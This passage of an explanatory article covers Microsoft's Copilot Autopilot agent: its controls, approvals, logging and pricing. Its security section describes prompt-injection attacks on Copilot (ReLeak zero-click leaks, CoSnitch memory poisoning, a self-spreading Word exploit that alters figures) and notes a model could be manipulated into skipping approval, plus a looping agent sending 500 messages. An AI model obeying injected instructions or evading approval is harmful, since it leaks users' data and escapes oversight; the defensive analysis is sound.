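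With Chat or Cowork alone, the manager would have had to remember finance's missing reply and reopen the comparison when the new price arrived. Autopilot saves this effort, but a mistake can also do damage for longer. For example, the contract might renew automatically unless the company cancels at least two weeks before the end date, which would make the real deadline day 7. If Autopilot overlooked that clause and worked towards day 21, it would present the options nine days too late. The manager could guard against this with little effort by asking Chat for the cancellation terms on the first day and checking the answer.

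### Automations

Cowork can also work without a new prompt each time. The Copilot app's Automations section runs Cowork tasks on a schedule or when a particular event occurs, such as when a matching email or Teams message arrives. Classmethod's *I tried setting up scheduled tasks in Copilot Cowork* shows the setup on screen. The user describes the task and its timing in the chat, and Cowork creates a schedule that the user can later edit, pause or delete.

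Some of Microsoft's examples for Autopilot and Cowork are almost the same. Cowork can send its user a briefing at nine every morning, much like Autopilot's daily launch email. For daily updates like these, an Autopilot routine and a Cowork automation do practically the same job.

The purchasing manager could also cover much of the three weeks with two automations. One would check every morning whether legal and finance had replied, and draft reminders if they hadn't. The other would update the comparison whenever the supplier wrote. But the manager would have to anticipate what could change. If the supplier's usual contact left and a replacement wrote from a new address, an automation that looked for the old address would not start. An agent working from the goal should recognise that the new message concerns the contract, though nobody has yet published a test of whether Autopilot does.

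Quickenden called Autopilot the first true long-running agent in Copilot. This is true if "long-running" means keeping the same goal over time, because each automated Cowork run is a separate task that ends. It is not true if the term means repeating work for weeks, which Copilot could already do.

Microsoft's *Copilot Tasks* presents an earlier agent that, like Autopilot, had its own computer. It worked in the background, with its own browser, and could watch used-car listings around the clock, contact dealers and book a test drive. Microsoft said at the time, "It's not autopilot. It's a copilot", saying that the user always controlled the final decision. The company now makes a similar promise about Autopilot, so user control no longer distinguishes the two.

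### Today and suggested tasks

Home is also getting a view called Today, which covers the user's email, calendar, Teams messages, meetings and Cowork tasks. It picks out what needs attention and, without being asked, prepares drafts and proposals for the user to approve. In November Microsoft was testing Today in a private preview with some Frontier customers.

A morning with Today might look much like the Ignite demonstration in which an Autopilot queued 40 draft replies. But Microsoft says Today prepares work and then waits for the user, whereas Autopilot can go on to follow up with a colleague who hasn't answered.

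Cowork also suggests tasks to its user. Below the text box, it may offer to prepare for the next day's customer call or answer a waiting message, based on the user's email, meetings and chats. Microsoft's November update (2026) describes these suggestions as help with deciding what to delegate. Cowork starts a suggested task only when the user picks it.

### Differences of kind and of degree

Autopilot differs in kind from Cowork because it has a separate identity. Cowork carries out every action through the user's account and can open only the files and emails that the user can open. According to Microsoft's October update, Autopilot has its own account, mailbox and files. The November introduction mentions only an identity in Agent 365.

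Because Autopilot has a separate account, other people can make requests of it directly. A colleague on the packaging contract could ask it for the latest comparison while the manager was on holiday. The colleague could also trigger a Cowork automation by email, but it would only do what the manager had set up in advance. Recipients can also see that a message came from an agent if it arrives from the agent's own mailbox, whereas an email from Cowork presumably appears under the user's name.

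Working towards a goal is harder to classify. In principle it is also a difference of kind, because a Cowork user specifies the task, while an Autopilot user can let the agent work out what needs doing. In practice, a careful user can get close to this with a project and a few automations, so how much Autopilot adds depends on how well it handles events the user didn't foresee.

The other differences are matters of degree. Cowork can continue while the user is away, though its browser tasks run in Microsoft Edge on the user's own computer. Outside Autopilot, Copilot can now also save preferences, decisions and recurring instructions from one session to the next in Workspaces, the app's shared areas for teams. Cowork cannot open files stored only on the user's computer, whereas Microsoft's October update includes local files among those Autopilot can use.

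### When a simpler mode is enough

On Cowork's product page, Microsoft recommends Chat for quick answers, a specialised agent for a narrow, repeatable task, and Cowork for work that spans several steps and applications. Microsoft doesn't explain on that page when to choose Autopilot.

A user who wants to read something and then act on it needs only Chat. Cowork suits a job whose finished result the user can describe, such as the workbook and the letter to the supplier. If the job repeats with the same steps, an automation is enough, and it is easier to check than an open-ended goal because the user knows what each run should produce. Autopilot makes the most sense when the next step depends on what other people do over several days.

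Cowork also has a longer record. It became generally available on 16 June (RCPmag, *Microsoft Announces General Availability of Copilot Cowork*, 2026), five months before Autopilot began to reach Frontier customers. Microsoft claims that nearly 80% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, use Cowork. That figure could include firms where only a few employees have tried it, and it does not measure how well Cowork works. Still, many more organisations have had the chance to find faults in Cowork than in Autopilot. For an important contract, the purchasing manager might reasonably use Cowork for the comparison, put the cancellation date in a calendar, and try Autopilot first on a project where a missed reminder would do little harm.

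## How Autopilot is kept within limits

Microsoft's Jacob Andreou conceded at the launch that the autonomy that makes a long-running agent useful also terrifies IT administrators, Constantin reported. Administrators normally give people and programs only the access their work requires. This is difficult with an agent that chooses its own next step, because nobody can list in advance what it will need.

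*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, argues that autonomy has both benefits and risks, and that developers can choose an agent's level of autonomy separately from its capability. For example, a company could let a very capable agent draft emails but not send them. Microsoft leaves part of this choice to its customers' administrators.

Suppose Autopilot is working on a procurement goal and tries to email a supplier to ask for a new delivery date, with the current order list attached. The email can go out only if the employer has given the user access to Autopilot, the agent can open the order list, and either the user or an automatic rule approves the email. Afterwards, a log should show what happened.

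### Access to Autopilot

Administrators manage Autopilot in the Microsoft 365 admin center, the website where a company controls its accounts and licences. They use the Autopilot page there to handle setup, onboarding and pending access requests, and the Copilot settings to control who can use the agent.

During the preview, the employer must also give the user access to the Frontier program. According to the notice in itelio's *Frontier Admin Control*, a single control now covers preview features across all apps and agents, and only users whom administrators enable there can try them. Agent 365, the system that gives Autopilot its identity, has its own preview features. Microsoft says only a global administrator, who holds the most powerful type of account in a tenant, can turn those on.

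In itelio's *New request and approval experience for Microsoft agents*, Microsoft describes how employees request Microsoft-built agents and how administrators approve or reject each person individually. The notice predates Autopilot's announcement, but Autopilot's pending requests probably work the same way. A cautious company could first approve only a few people whose work carries little risk.

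An administrator who approves the purchasing manager's request for an Autopilot doesn't know what goal the manager will give it. The goal might be to summarize late deliveries each week or to negotiate with suppliers. Microsoft mentions no setting that limits which goals a user can choose, so any limits on an overly ambitious goal have to come from the later controls.

### What Autopilot can open

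Autopilot has to open the order list to attach it. Microsoft says Autopilot respects the permissions an organisation sets, but doesn't say how the agent's permissions combine with the user's. Microsoft's related products handle this in two different ways.

The Scout desktop app ran under its user's identity, so it could find the order list without help. It could also open a salary spreadsheet if the user had access to one.

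Baeke explains that when a company builds its own agent, an administrator's consent to an operation such as reading mail doesn't give the agent access to any team's data. The agent's manager then gives it access to particular sites and groups, much as for a new employee. The agent cannot open the order list until somebody grants it access, which is safer but takes more work.

Autopilot has its own account but also collects receipts from its user's inbox, so it appears to need a mixture of its own access and its user's. If Microsoft lets it open everything the user can, the separate account makes its actions easier to trace but does little to limit the damage it could do. If the user instead grants access folder by folder, Autopilot will often lack a document it needs, and an impatient user may end up sharing everything.

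Permissions also don't limit where Autopilot can send a document. Autopilot might be allowed to open an order list that includes a rival supplier's prices, and then attach it to the email. Microsoft reduces this risk for the agents that customers build in Copilot Studio. According to Baeke, these agents work only with people inside the company and cannot use documents with protected sensitivity labels, which companies put on confidential files. Microsoft has not announced the same limits for Autopilot, which would be of little use for chasing suppliers if it could not deal with people outside the company.

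Administrators can also keep Autopilot's sessions in the cloud, where the agent can't reach files and programs that exist only on an employee's laptop. Allowing sessions on laptops makes the agent more useful, but the company then has to protect more machines from its mistakes.

In its November update on Agent 365, Microsoft (2026) announced tools for this second case. They help security teams find agents on employees' computers, contain what the agents run, and restrict a risky agent without cutting off the employee's own access. Restricting only the agent requires it to have its own identity, because if it signs in as its user, blocking the account locks out both.

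### Approval and automatic approval

According to the setup notice that TecStudio described, Autopilot may have to wait for the user's approval after it writes the email and attaches the list, though not at every step. Microsoft's introduction does not list the actions that need approval by default.

Scout paused before sending any email. KBY Technologies' *MC1583195* summarises Cowork's rules from a governance page that Microsoft last updated on 2 December. By default, Cowork's automated tasks also stop for approval before they contact anyone or change a system that others use, but users can approve these actions in advance when they set up a task. For government customers, every action needs explicit approval, even in automated tasks. If Microsoft applies similar rules to Autopilot, the email to the supplier would wait for the purchasing manager's approval, unless the manager had authorised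 such emails in advance.

Administrators can change this with a setting that controls "whether agent actions auto-approve". With automatic approval on, the email could go out as soon as Autopilot finished it, before anyone had a chance to notice the rival's prices in the attachment. Permissions would still limit what the agent can open, and the log would still help the company investigate afterwards.

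Automatic approval is reasonable for actions that are easy to undo, such as adding a row to a draft workbook, but a company might still want a person to approve every email to an outsider. Microsoft doesn't say in the introduction whether the setting can vary by kind of action or by group of users. If a single switch covers everything, administrators will have to choose between many interruptions and very little supervision.

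How well approval works also depends on whether ordinary software enforces it or the AI model determines when to request it. Software can hold back every email to an outside address, regardless of the model's assessment. A model can misjudge when approval is needed, and an attacker may be able to manipulate it into skipping the request. Scout combined the two methods for typed commands, since it could never run destructive ones, even with the user's permission. Microsoft has not described how Autopilot divides this work between software and the model.

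### Agent 365 and the logs

Microsoft launched Agent 365, its system for governing agents, in May 2026, and by mid-November organisations had registered more than 50 million agents in it. Many come from other companies, including Salesforce, Google and Anthropic. The Agent 365 register shows where each agent comes from, who owns it and which tools it uses. Administrators can apply security policies to an agent's identity or revoke its access.

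The number of registered agents is evidence that companies use the register, but not that they monitor the agents in it. An administrator responsible for thousands of agents cannot follow each one, so the overview in the admin center summarizes the last 30 days of activity and, according to Microsoft, flags risks, pending requests and agents without owners. In November, Microsoft also began previewing a continuously updated risk assessment of each agent. It appears in the admin center and in Microsoft's security, identity and data protection tools.

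Quickenden asks of Autopilot, among other questions, "Who is watching the agents?" Part of Microsoft's answer is to use more agents. Quickenden points to Microsoft Perception, a multi-agent security system that Microsoft released at Ignite to help defenders keep up with attackers who use AI. This may be necessary given the numbers involved, but a company then has to trust the watching agents too.

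Autopilot's own reports give administrators totals, such as spending and the most active groups. Investigating the email to the supplier would require a record of that individual action, which these reports don't provide. Baeke found that Agent 365 shows the activity and tool calls of company-built agents. For agents from some other platforms, Agent 365 can show what someone asked, what the agent did, which models and tools it called, and whether it succeeded. Companies can also audit agents in Purview, Microsoft's data protection and compliance system, which Microsoft says shows where agents expose sensitive data.

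Autopilot probably leaves a similar record, since its identity is in Agent 365. To be useful in a dispute with the supplier, the record would need to include the email's text, the attachment and the name of whoever approved the email. It should also show whether the agent sent the email under automatic approval. Otherwise the company could not tell whether the purchasing manager had overlooked the rival's prices or had never seen the email.

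### Instructions hidden in messages and files

The best-documented risk is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions for an AI model in an email, document or web page. It works because a language model receives the user's request and the material it reads as one stream of text, with no fully reliable way to determine which instructions to follow. For example, the purchasing manager might not notice that a supplier's reply contains a line addressed to the agent.

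Researchers found several such weaknesses in Copilot in 2026. None reported testing Autopilot, but it belongs to the same product family and reads the same kinds of material.

The most recent case is ReLeak, a set of three attacks that Cato AI Labs, a security research group, found in Microsoft 365 Copilot. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026), an attacker only had to send an email, which the recipient did not need to open. When the recipient later asked Copilot something ordinary, Copilot retrieved the email along with other material and leaked private data to the attacker. Microsoft had documented a block on outgoing traffic that should have prevented the leak in one case, but the block failed. Fadilpašić (2026), in *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot*, presents ReLeak as a campaign to steal data.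 That headline is misleading, because the researchers know of no real-world use of the attacks.

The ReLeak attacks began with a request from the user. Autopilot gathers messages on its own, so an attack using a similar weakness might not require one. Requiring approval before Autopilot sends messages would not necessarily help, since the ReLeak attacks got data out without Copilot sending an email.

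In August the security company Varonis reported a chain of flaws called CoSnitch, which also let Copilot leak sensitive data. The attack involved planting material in Copilot's lasting memory, according to TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions*. This is a particular concern for Autopilot, which relies on its memory for weeks at a time. For instance, a false entry about a supplier's bank details could affect a payment long after the agent had finished with the message that planted it.

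A third researcher hid instructions in a Word document that made Copilot alter the figures in a report. Copilot also copied the instructions into the finished file, so they could spread to the next document. Constantin (2026) reported on 30 July, in *Microsoft Copilot’s ‘Word worm’ still works 144 days after disclosure*, that Microsoft had issued two fixes without closing the underlying flaw. A person working on one report at a time might notice a changed figure, but an Autopilot that prepares a report every morning could pass the instructions through many files before anyone noticed.

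Microsoft has mainly responded by fixing each weakness. It patched the three ReLeak attacks between 17 September and 15 November, and fixed CoSnitch on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. These patches stop the known attacks but don't resolve the model's underlying difficulty, as the Word case shows.

Companies can also keep suspicious material away from the model. Asböck (2026), in *Restrict processing of external emails in Microsoft 365 Copilot and Copilot Chat*, describes a preview setting that stops Microsoft 365 Copilot and Copilot Chat from using external or untrusted emails. The setting is off by default, and Asböck does not list Autopilot among the products it covers. Even if it does apply to Autopilot, a purchasing department could hardly use it, because it would also block genuine replies from the supplier. It would be much better suited to an Autopilot that only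 prepares internal reports.

### Files shared too widely

An agent can also leak information without any attacker. Many companies have files that are open to far more people than their owners realise, such as a pay review in a folder that the whole company can read. These files do little harm as long as nobody looks for them, but an AI system that searches everything its user can open will find them.

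Companies had this problem with Copilot from the start. Writing 42 months after its launch, Redmond (2026), in *Microsoft Copilot Implementation To Dos in Late 2026*, calls the early lack of guardrails "staggering" and recalls how freely the AI moved through SharePoint, Microsoft's system for shared files and internal websites. The criticism comes from someone close to the work, since Redmond writes for IT professionals who run these systems.

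Autopilot could make the problem worse, because it also passes on what it finds. A Chat user who comes across the pay review can close it and say nothing, but Autopilot might use it as background for a status email to 30 people.

Microsoft's Purview reports where agents expose sensitive data, and in November Microsoft set out how companies can govern their SharePoint content before they give Copilot and agents access to it. Customers still have to do most of the cleanup themselves. Microsoft says Autopilot respects permissions, but that doesn't protect a file whose permissions are wrong. A company that has never reviewed its shared folders should probably do so before it approves its first Autopilot.

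### Mistakes without anyone watching

A person who sends a supplier the wrong date usually does it once, but an agent can repeat the mistake every time it runs. If a routine runs every 30 minutes and starts to fail at six on a Friday evening, it will run 124 times before eight on Monday morning, and each run could send the supplier another reminder.

The closest real case is the OpenClaw agent that got stuck in a loop and sent 500 messages, which shows that an always-on agent can fail this way. OpenClaw is not a Microsoft product, and nobody has published a similar incident with Autopilot, though few people had used it by early December.

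Several of Microsoft's safeguards could stop the loop. Requiring approval before each email would stop it at the first message, and administrators can block the agent once they notice the problem. A spending limit might eventually stop it too, though 124 short emails may cost very little. An hourly limit on messages would be a simple protection against this failure, but Microsoft doesn't mention one. A company can't reliably take back an email that has reached a supplier, although it can restore a damaged file from an earlier version.

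Approval is a weaker safeguard if people give it by habit. Someone who has approved 60 harmless reminders is unlikely to read the next one as carefully as the first. Users may also forget what they have approved. KBY Technologies points out that a user who authorises a recurring Cowork task may not remember, weeks later, what it can send or to whom. The same could happen with an Autopilot goal, which can last just as long.

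No one has measured how carefully Autopilot's users read what they approve, so this criticism rests on general experience with warnings and confirmation boxes. Microsoft promises to involve the user only in decisions that need a person, which is a sensible response because people pay more attention to rare questions. But it works only if the agent correctly recognises those decisions. A company could check by occasionally comparing what its employees approved with what Autopilot then did.

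### Responsibility for what the agent sends

If the supplier acts on a wrong delivery date, several parties could be at fault. The purchasing manager set the goal, an administrator may have switched on automatic approval, and Microsoft built the agent.

Microsoft addresses this question for the agents that companies build themselves. Its documentation on their life cycle, which Microsoft dates to August 2026, divides responsibility among four roles:

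- An Azure administrator decides what the platform runs on and who can build on it. Azure is Microsoft's cloud service.
- A developer decides what the agent does, and the conditions under which it should work.
- A tenant administrator decides whether the agent may operate in the organisation, and under which policy.
- A manager takes on an individual agent, gives it access to the team's resources, monitors it and eventually removes it.

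Microsoft claims that "nothing important falls between them", but admits an important exception in the same document. If an agent fails outside the conditions the developer built and tested it for, who is at fault depends on whether anyone stated those conditions.

The division fits Autopilot only loosely. Microsoft is the developer, and the user presumably takes the manager's place. But Microsoft does not state in its introduction the conditions for which it has tested Autopilot, such as how complicated a procurement process can be before the agent becomes unreliable. Without this information, neither the administrator nor the user can easily judge whether a goal is suitable. Microsoft also recognises that the person who takes on an agent may be the wrong one to judge how much access it needs, and its documentation provides for an "access manager" to judge this instead. An Autopilot user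 who wants a job done quickly has the same conflict of interest.

Heil (2026) writes in *Agent Governance Is a Team Sport* that the people who make an agent see a digital teammate, while administrators see a new actor whose access, costs and behaviour they have to govern. Heil, who holds Microsoft's MVP award for outside experts, is writing about agents built in Copilot Studio, but an Autopilot's user and the IT department are likely to differ in the same way. Baeke, who built such an agent, says that whoever takes one on must answer for "something that behaves like an employee".

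These roles define who does what inside a company, but the supplier did not agree to them and would presumably hold the company to what its agent wrote. The safest course for the company is to name someone in advance who must approve any message that makes a commitment.

### What colleagues can see, privacy and records

Users name their own Autopilots, and the one Microsoft showed at Ignite was called Sebastian. A colleague who receives a message from Sebastian might reasonably think Sebastian is a person. Microsoft has not published the label or wording, if any, that tells people they are dealing with an AI agent. A colleague may be able to look up the account in the company directory, but someone outside the company, such as a supplier, would have to judge from the message alone.

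Agent 365 helps IT and security staff tell agents apart from people, but colleagues and customers do not normally use it. A company can largely solve this problem with its own rule, such as requiring every Autopilot's name to include the word "agent" and the name of its user.

Colleagues also have less say than the user over their own information. During setup, Autopilot maps its user's collaborators and work patterns, so it processes messages from people who never chose to use it. Someone who tells the purchasing manager about a family illness, to explain a late report, may not expect an agent to remember it. According to Baeke, each agent built in Copilot Studio has one shared memory for everyone it works with. If Autopilot's memory works the same way, a detail from one conversation could appear in a reply to someone else. Microsoft has not described how Autopilot separates what it learns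 from different people.

Microsoft says in its introduction to Autopilot that the agent runs within the tenant's security boundary. It was more specific about data when it introduced Scout. In a notice that itelio republished, Microsoft confirmed that Scout could store new customer data and advised companies to consult their security and compliance staff before turning it on.

That assurance does not specify which of Autopilot's notes a company must keep. Many businesses have to retain correspondence for years and produce it in a lawsuit or an audit. The email to the supplier is clearly correspondence. Autopilot's plan, its memory and the drafts the purchasing manager rejected are harder to classify, but in a dispute they might be the only evidence of why the agent offered the supplier a particular date.

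## Who can use Autopilot and what it costs

So far, only customers in Microsoft's previews can use Autopilot. They pay a fixed monthly licence fee for each user, plus a charge for the work the agent does. Microsoft has published the licence fee and the price of a unit of work, but not how many units Autopilot typically uses.

### The release so far

Autopilot's private preview is open only to customers Microsoft selects, and the company planned to expand it at the end of September 2026. On 17 November it began releasing the agent to organisations in the Frontier program. Spataro wrote only that the rollout was beginning, so some of those organisations may have received access later.

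The other two parts of the Copilot app are further along. Home became generally available on 17 November, and Code was due to follow within weeks.

Cowork, Code and Autopilot will become visible to everyone with a Copilot licence at the end of January 2027, according to ChangePilot's *Microsoft 365 December 2026 Updates* (2026), a digest of Microsoft's notices to administrators. Organisations that have chosen to receive new features late will see them a month later.

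Asböck (2026) explains in *Updates to the Copilot Premium pricing model* that all users will see the advanced features but can use them only if their organisation has enabled billing by credits. In February, an employee may therefore find Autopilot in the app but be unable to start it. ChangePilot advises administrators to decide beforehand how they will handle requests for access.

By early December, Microsoft hadn't given a date for Autopilot's general release or listed the countries where it is or isn't available. Availability could still differ by region, because some Frontier features need models from outside providers such as Anthropic, and organisations can block those models. On 9 December, Microsoft will turn on Anthropic's Claude models by default for British and EU organisations that haven't chosen whether to allow them. Microsoft hasn't said whether Autopilot needs these models.

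Microsoft has not announced a consumer version of Autopilot. Office Watch expects Copilot's agent features to reach home subscribers eventually, with usage charges, but gives no date.

### What an organisation needs

An employee can use Autopilot during the preview only if the organisation has arranged four things:

- **A Microsoft 365 Copilot licence for the employee.** Users without one do not see Frontier features at all.
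- **Access to the Frontier program.** This is off by default. An administrator can turn it on for everyone or for specific users, and new features may take three hours to appear.
- **Usage-based billing.** The organisation needs a payment method and a spending policy that covers both the employee and Autopilot.
- **Access to Autopilot itself.** An administrator grants this separately.

Each condition can block access by itself. Microsoft says Frontier membership does not switch an agent back on if an administrator has switched it off.

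Setting up access and payment may involve several people. An administrator responsible for AI can open the Frontier program to users and write a spending policy, but only a global or billing administrator can choose how the company pays. In a large company, these administrators may work in different departments. A small company might leave all of the setup to the IT firm that sells it the licences.

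Microsoft also warns that Frontier features may change. A Chat user would probably notice a change the next time they asked a question, but an Autopilot could start behaving differently in the middle of a long task, such as a supplier review it has been working on for three weeks.

### What the licence covers

The standard Copilot licence costs $30 per user per month. Businesses can instead buy Copilot Business for up to 300 users. Microsoft announced that licence at $21 per user per month and is offering it for $18 until 31 December 2026 to customers who commit to a year and pay annually.

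The licence covers what Microsoft calls everyday AI, which includes Chat and the Copilot features in Word, Excel, PowerPoint, Outlook and Teams. Users can choose among several models or let Auto choose. Usage is limited, but Nicole Herskowitz, a Microsoft vice president, says most people never reach the limits. Those who do can switch to Auto at no extra cost or pay to continue with the model they prefer. ChangePilot expects the paid option to become generally available in mid-December.

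The licence doesn't cover Autopilot, Cowork, Code or the most advanced models, such as Claude Fable and GPT Astra. Asböck stresses that users need both the licence and credits, so a company can't skip the $30 licence and pay only for Autopilot's work.

Herskowitz justifies the split by arguing that a more capable model makes no difference to an everyday task such as summarising a document, as Millward reports in *Microsoft Enables Consumption Billing By Default For Copilot Business* (2026). Microsoft can therefore offer those tasks at a fixed price, but the cost of providing longer work varies much more. *Microsoft Makes Metered AI Default-On for New CSP Copilot Business Sales* (2026), from Frontier, a research site that shares its name with Microsoft's program, compares this with ordinary software. An employee who opens Excel more often barely changes Microsoft's costs, whereas an agent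 can use far more computing power on one task than on another. Autopilot is an extreme case because it can keep working overnight and at weekends.

Microsoft also has a commercial reason. Nadella told investors in April that every Microsoft business that charges per user would become "a per-user and usage business" (Directions on Microsoft, 2026). He later told them that charging for both increases average revenue per user.

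### Copilot Credits

Microsoft measures an agent's work in Copilot Credits, which cost one US cent each. The number of credits a task uses depends on four things:

- which AI models the agent uses
- how long it runs
- how much material it needs to take into account
- which actions it takes

Microsoft divides tasks into three rough sizes. A light task, such as writing a weekly status update from a handful of sources, uses up to 300 credits, or $3. A medium task, such as producing a briefing document, a spreadsheet and a presentation for a meeting, uses up to 700 credits, or $7. A heavy task, such as finding patterns in months of data about how customers use a product, uses more than 700 credits, and Microsoft gives no upper limit.

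These sizes suit tasks with a clear end, like those people give Cowork. They are harder to apply to Autopilot, which may write one email and then wait four days for a reply. If Microsoft counts only the time when a model is working, the wait could cost almost nothing. But Microsoft hasn't explained whether customers also pay for the agent's dedicated computing power while it is idle.

Microsoft has not published a figure for Autopilot's typical consumption. In July, the reseller Sherweb wrote that Scout's price would vary with usage and that Microsoft had yet to provide guidance. In September, Office Watch complained that there was no price list for a day of Autopilot activity.

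The nearest published guide is for Cowork. Millward (2026), in *Microsoft Delays Default Copilot Usage-Based Billing To Dec. 1*, reports Microsoft's example of what one user can do with 4,000 credits, or $40, in a month. Each week, the user could prepare for a customer meeting, sort the inbox and review sales risks. Over the month, they could also answer two requests for proposals and produce one pitch deck. These 15 tasks would average about 267 credits, or $2.67, each.

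The average is lower than one might expect, because answering a request for proposals sounds like more than a light task. Microsoft may have chosen examples that use few credits. Many tasks may also use far fewer credits than the top of their range.

### A worked example

The table assumes that an employee has Autopilot send a status email on each of 21 working days and prepare a set of meeting documents once a week. It also assumes that each email uses 300 credits and each set of documents uses 700, the highest figures Microsoft gives for light and medium tasks. **These credit figures are assumptions because Microsoft has published none for Autopilot**, but the prices are Microsoft's.

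| Monthly cost | One user | 100 users |
|---|---|---|
| Copilot licence at $30 | $30 | $3,000 |
| 21 status emails at 300 credits | $63 | $6,300 |
| 4 sets of meeting documents at 700 credits | $28 | $2,800 |
| **Total** | **$121** | **$12,100** |

On these assumptions, Autopilot's work costs three times as much as the licence. If the 25 tasks instead averaged 267 credits, as in Microsoft's Cowork example, the total would be about $97 for one user and $9,700 for 100 users.

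The example leaves out the monitoring that makes Autopilot different from Cowork. An agent that checked for news every 30 minutes, day and night, would make 1,440 checks in a 30-day month. At one credit per check, that would add $14.40 per user. At five credits, it would add $72, more than the cost of the daily emails. Microsoft hasn't disclosed how often Autopilot checks or whether a check that finds nothing uses credits, which may be the most important missing details for a customer estimating a bill.

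A company also doesn't need to give Autopilot to everyone with a licence. If only 10 of the 100 employees used it as in the table, the monthly total would be $3,910. A trial of that size would show how much the agent consumes more reliably than an estimate based on Cowork.

### Spending limits and alerts

Companies control this spending in the Cost Management section of the Microsoft 365 admin center, as Microsoft's *Managing AI experiences enabled by usage-based billing* explains. Its June version covers only Cowork and Work IQ's programming interface, but Microsoft has since added other products. The same rules probably apply to Autopilot, which Millward lists among the preview products that use usage-based billing.

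An administrator starts by creating a spending policy, which specifies who can use credits, on which services, and how the company pays. The first policy covers the whole organisation by default. The administrator can add a monthly limit for the policy and another for each user, or set no limit. Microsoft recommends a limit per user so that one person can't spend everyone's credits.

Further policies can cover particular groups. For instance, a company might allow its purchasing department 10,000 credits per person and everyone else 1,000, and charge each department's work to its own budget.

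Unless an administrator turns off the default setting, a billing policy automatically includes new services as Microsoft adds them to credit billing. A policy that a company wrote for Cowork in June could therefore also cover Autopilot charges. The other access conditions still prevent unexpected charges during the preview, but the Frontier requirement will presumably end once Autopilot is generally available.

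Administrators can choose a level of spending at which Microsoft emails them. The emails then continue weekly until the month ends or somebody changes the limit. A separate alert goes out when an individual user reaches 70% of their allowance. These alerts don't stop spending, so a company that sets an alert but no limit relies on somebody to read the email and act.

When users reach a limit, they lose access to the services until the first of the next month. They can ask for more credits, and an administrator can raise the limit or move them to a more generous policy. With Cowork, a user usually has to postpone the next task, but Autopilot may already be in the middle of one. If it runs out of credits on the 20th and a supplier asks an urgent question on the 22nd, the question could go unanswered for more than a week. Microsoft hasn't explained whether Autopilot saves its work when credits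 run out, warns the people waiting for it, or resumes automatically the next month.

A company can also buy credits in advance for a year at a discount. Once those run out, Microsoft charges the normal rate for further use, so the bill is capped only if the company also sets a limit.

### Default billing for small businesses

Companies normally have to switch on usage-based billing themselves. *New Microsoft 365 Copilot Business subscriptions from CSP Partners* (Asböck, 2026) describes three steps: an administrator enables the billing, somebody creates a spending policy, and an Azure administrator connects the policy to a subscription that is billed for the charges. Microsoft plans to do all three automatically for new Copilot Business customers.

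Reports have given different starting dates for Copilot's default usage-based billing because Microsoft changed its plan twice. Microsoft's *September 2026 announcements* (2026) set 2 November for licences bought through its partners, the IT firms that resell its products. In early October, Microsoft moved the date to 1 December. Millward's *Microsoft Delays Default Copilot Usage-Based Billing Again, Citing Partner Feedback* (2026) reported that on 4 November Microsoft postponed the change again, to some time between January and March 2027. Microsoft said it was giving partners "extra time to prepare". Its *December 2026 announcements* (2026) list no such change for 1 December.

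Purchases made directly from Microsoft had a separate date of 19 October, according to a customer notice republished in DeltaPulse's *Simplifying AI access* (2026). Millward describes both delays as applying to sales through partners, so default billing has probably already begun for direct purchases.

The change affects businesses that buy Copilot Business, alone or in a bundle with other Microsoft 365 software. It will also affect businesses that work through a partner to add seats to an existing subscription, upgrade to Copilot Business or transfer a subscription from another partner. A business that keeps its current subscription as it is will see no change, and Microsoft will leave any existing spending policy in place. The change does not apply to the $30 licence for larger organisations.

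For partner sales, Microsoft has set a default limit of 4,000 credits, or $40, per user per month. A business with 100 users would pay only for the credits it used, up to $4,000 a month on top of its licences. At $21 per licence, it would pay at most $6,100 a month for Copilot with this limit. A user with the workload in the earlier table would use up the 4,000 credits by about the end of the second working week.

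Partners can lower the limit, or set it to zero to stop the charges. At the time of the first delay, they had to do this separately for each customer or write software to automate it. Microsoft has promised partners at least 30 days to test the system before it takes effect.

During the preview, a business still needs Frontier access to use Autopilot, even with default billing. But default billing removes one of the steps at which a small company would otherwise have to decide whether it wants an agent billed by usage.

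### Criticism of the price and Microsoft's reply

Office Watch summarises the change as the end of "all you can eat" AI for a flat fee and warns that businesses may pay more. The Frontier research site calls the new system a "meter behind the seat". It is more concerned about later additions than about the first bill, because once a company has a payment method and a policy that accepts new services, Microsoft can easily add more.

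There is already some evidence that usage is hard to predict, though it is not about Autopilot. Chris Regan, whose company sells and manages Microsoft products, told Millward that most of his customers stay within what their licences include. But he said some users he would never have expected to rely on agents reach their quota a week into the month and then repeatedly ask for more.

Other partners are less worried. John Snyder, who runs another such company, doesn't expect the default billing to be a "big deal", because the customers it affects already pay for Azure by usage. Chris Miller of ATB Technologies says that with monitoring, a customer can avoid a $5,000 bill at the end of the month. Both have relevant experience, but partners also earn money by helping customers manage these charges, and Regan calls Cowork "a new revenue stream".

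Microsoft replies that customers pay only for what they use, within limits they control, and that everyday work keeps its fixed price. Herskowitz criticises other companies for charging by usage even for everyday tasks, because businesses may then ration access to AI. Microsoft claims that its $30 licence covers 15 everyday tasks that could lead to extra charges under the $20 licences for Claude and ChatGPT. This comparison comes from the seller and leaves out the cost of long-running agents. The Frontier site notes that OpenAI and Anthropic also offer business contracts that charge separately for usage, so a company that wants to avoid these charges may not gain much by switching.

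Herskowitz's argument about rationing also applies to Autopilot. A manager who has to justify $91 a month per person may give the agent to only a few employees or tell them to use it sparingly. That may be sensible, but it fits poorly with an agent that Microsoft promotes as always on.

Microsoft's spending limits can prevent a runaway bill if somebody sets them. With a cap of $40, a company knows the most it will pay for each user's Autopilot, but not how much work it will get for that money or whether the agent will still be working on the 15th of the month. Microsoft could reduce this uncertainty by publishing how much typical Autopilot goals consume, as it has for Cowork tasks.

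## How reviewers and analysts received it

By early December 2026, no independent hands-on review of Autopilot seems to have appeared. Reporters based their September coverage on Microsoft's announcement, interviews and demonstrations, and analysts and consultants gave their opinions around the time of the Ignite keynote in November. Supporters mostly praise the identity and security systems around Autopilot, while sceptics mostly point to its cost or to Microsoft's record with earlier AI products.

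The restricted release partly explains the lack of reviews. Microsoft's *Autopilot rolling out in Frontier* describes a gradual rollout. Journalists can sign up for most new chatbots in minutes, but they could try Autopilot only through an employer that met all the preview's conditions.

### People who have used Autopilot or Scout

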